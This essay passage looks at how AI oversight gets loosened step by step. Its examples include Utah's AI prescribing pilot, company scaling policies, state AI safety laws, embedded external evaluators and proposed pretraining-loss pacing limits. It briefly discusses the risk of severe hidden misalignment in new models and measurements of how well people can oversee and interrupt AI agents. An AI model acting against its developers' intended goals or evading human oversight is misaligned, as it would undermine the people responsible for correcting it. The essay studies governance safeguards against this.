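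A pilot in Utah loosens oversight of an AI based on the number of patients instead of days. Becker's Hospital Review (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes an AI from the company Nolla Health that can prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, physicians review the AI's decisions after they are made, and after that they check only a weekly sample.

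The schedule keeps the company from loosening review whenever it likes and gives physicians time to find common mistakes, but it can't rule out rare ones. If the AI made no serious mistakes with the first 100 patients, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 patients without one, the rate could still be as high as about 0.6%.

The schedule sets out when to take the next step, but a stopping point also needs a last step or a result that would halt the series. For example, a rule could restore full review if the weekly sample contained more than a certain number of errors. The pilot's real limit is its short list of treatments, all applied to the skin, so most of the AI's mistakes should be fairly minor. But Utah could approve a longer list later. It had already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications, so the state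 could, like the self-torturer, keep going further through a series of steps that are each sensible on their own.

### Plans that outsiders hold

A company can't easily bind itself with a document it can rewrite. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A law the company can't repeal can hold it to its plan more firmly.

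Existing state laws mostly require companies to have a plan and tell people about it. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) compares two of them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 1, 2027, New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to have safety frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

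SB 53 also requires a developer to follow its published framework. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This makes Quinn's question part of the law insofar as the company must give a reason for the change. But the company doesn't have to show that the reason is new, and the law doesn't set the stopping point.

Companies can also keep their legal obligations separate from their more ambitious promises. Anthropic meets these requirements through documents that include a separate compliance framework, while its scaling policy remains voluntary. OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework to match California and European Union law, and said its main framework includes internal practices that go beyond those laws. Outsiders can enforce only what the law covers. The penalties may also be too small to outweigh the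 gains from another step. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue.

Outside assessors can see more than a published framework reveals. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI described a similar arrangement with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication. Assessors can tell a company and the public how much autonomy the company has given its AI. A company may find it embarrassing to ignore such a warning, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given its assessors the power to stop it.

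The SAFE AI Act, a draft federal law described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026), would provide such a power. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR has found, they would double five times in that period and become 32 times as long. A limit on pace would also need a limit on total capability, or a company could still eventually reach any level.

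### Comparing the latest step with the start

White thinks the self-torturer goes wrong by comparing each setting only with the one before. To avoid this, a company could compare what its AI may do now with what it allowed several years ago, and ask whether it would have agreed to the whole change at once. Anthropic made a similar comparison when it explained its rewritten policy. It said that language models were essentially chat programs in September 2023 but can now browse the web, run code and act on their own over many steps. But it used the comparison to explain why new risks keep appearing. No company or regulator seems to require anyone to ask whether the whole advance in autonomy was worth it.

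Anthropic's Risk Reports come nearest to this. Every three to six months, the company must assess the risk remaining after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. Even if a model were only slightly riskier than the last one, the company would have to acknowledge a high total risk. This resembles Andreou's appraisal categories, which are used to judge a setting in itself rather than by comparison with its neighbour. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally decide whether the assessment is good enough. The board and the trust must also approve it if the argument relies heavily on the risks that rivals already pose.

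Between reports, Anthropic must publish a new analysis if a model poses significantly more of certain risks than every model it has already analysed. This catches some gradual increases that a comparison with the previous release would miss. Suppose each release adds 4 units of risk and an increase of 10 counts as significant. No release would differ significantly from the one before, but the third would be 12 units above the last model analysed. But each analysis resets the comparison, so a company could repeatedly approve increases of 12 units unless it also judged the total.

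Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also draws on past experience in its judgments, arguing that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the new ones. (A misaligned model pursues goals its developers did not intend.) The report gives other arguments too, and lists among its limitations the possibility that models change suddenly as they grow. This limitation matters because, in a series with a hidden limit, a record of safe steps is weak evidence that the next one will be safe.

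Companies have begun to publish comparisons of their models' capability that go back several years. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports how well 13 of the company's models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, predict text after the first phase of training. OpenAI tested them all on the same set of data from its own code. The measure, called loss, falls as predictions improve. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. Someone who compared each model only with its predecessor could easily miss such a change.

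Pachocki proposed using this measure to set common limits. Developers would promise not to cross a given level until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. His proposal is much closer to Quinn's plan than a waiting period is, because it includes both a place to stop and a condition for going on.

But the measure has serious drawbacks. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and noted that loss leaves out the second phase of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Davidmanheim objected in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that the companies divide text into different units, so one can't simply compare their figures. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity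 as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover thought that a limit would help, but that developers could get around it and that other ways of pacing development would be better.

Loss also doesn't measure autonomy, since two companies can give the same model very different permissions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is more useful for that purpose. It covers how much AI research AI systems do, how well people can oversee and interrupt AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic published a snapshot of all three from September 2026. If it keeps the same definitions, it could compare later measurements with that snapshot.

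### The case against a fixed stopping point

If the self-torturer stops a step too early, he loses $10,000. If an AI company stops too early, much of the harm falls on other people, such as patients who may wait longer for treatments that AI could have helped to find. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. The risk of such delays is a strong argument against stopping permanently at an arbitrary level, but a weaker one against a pause. Amodei thinks a slower pace is worth its drawbacks, though he calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

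Companies may also set the line before they know enough to place it well. Anthropic decided in 2024 that it had set the danger threshold for models' ability to survive on their own too low, and it has struggled to define the threshold for automated research. If it had never allowed itself to revise early mistakes like these, it would have lost some useful work. But a line can also be set too high, so companies have reason to say in advance what evidence would move it in either direction and who would judge that evidence.

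Stopping may also give the lead to a more careless developer. In June 2026, Anthropic argued that one company stopping alone would not make the field stop, and warned that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead" (Quartz, 2026). It thought a credible slowdown would need several leading companies in different countries to agree to the same conditions and check on one another. Checking would be difficult, because training an AI model is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

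This is a good reason for a company not to promise that it will stop indefinitely whatever its rivals do, but it could still make smaller promises. Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks while its competitors were free to continue, so it evidently considered a delay of that length acceptable. It could commit in advance to a similar delay at each new threshold, including in a close race with a careless rival, where it promises no delay under its present policy.
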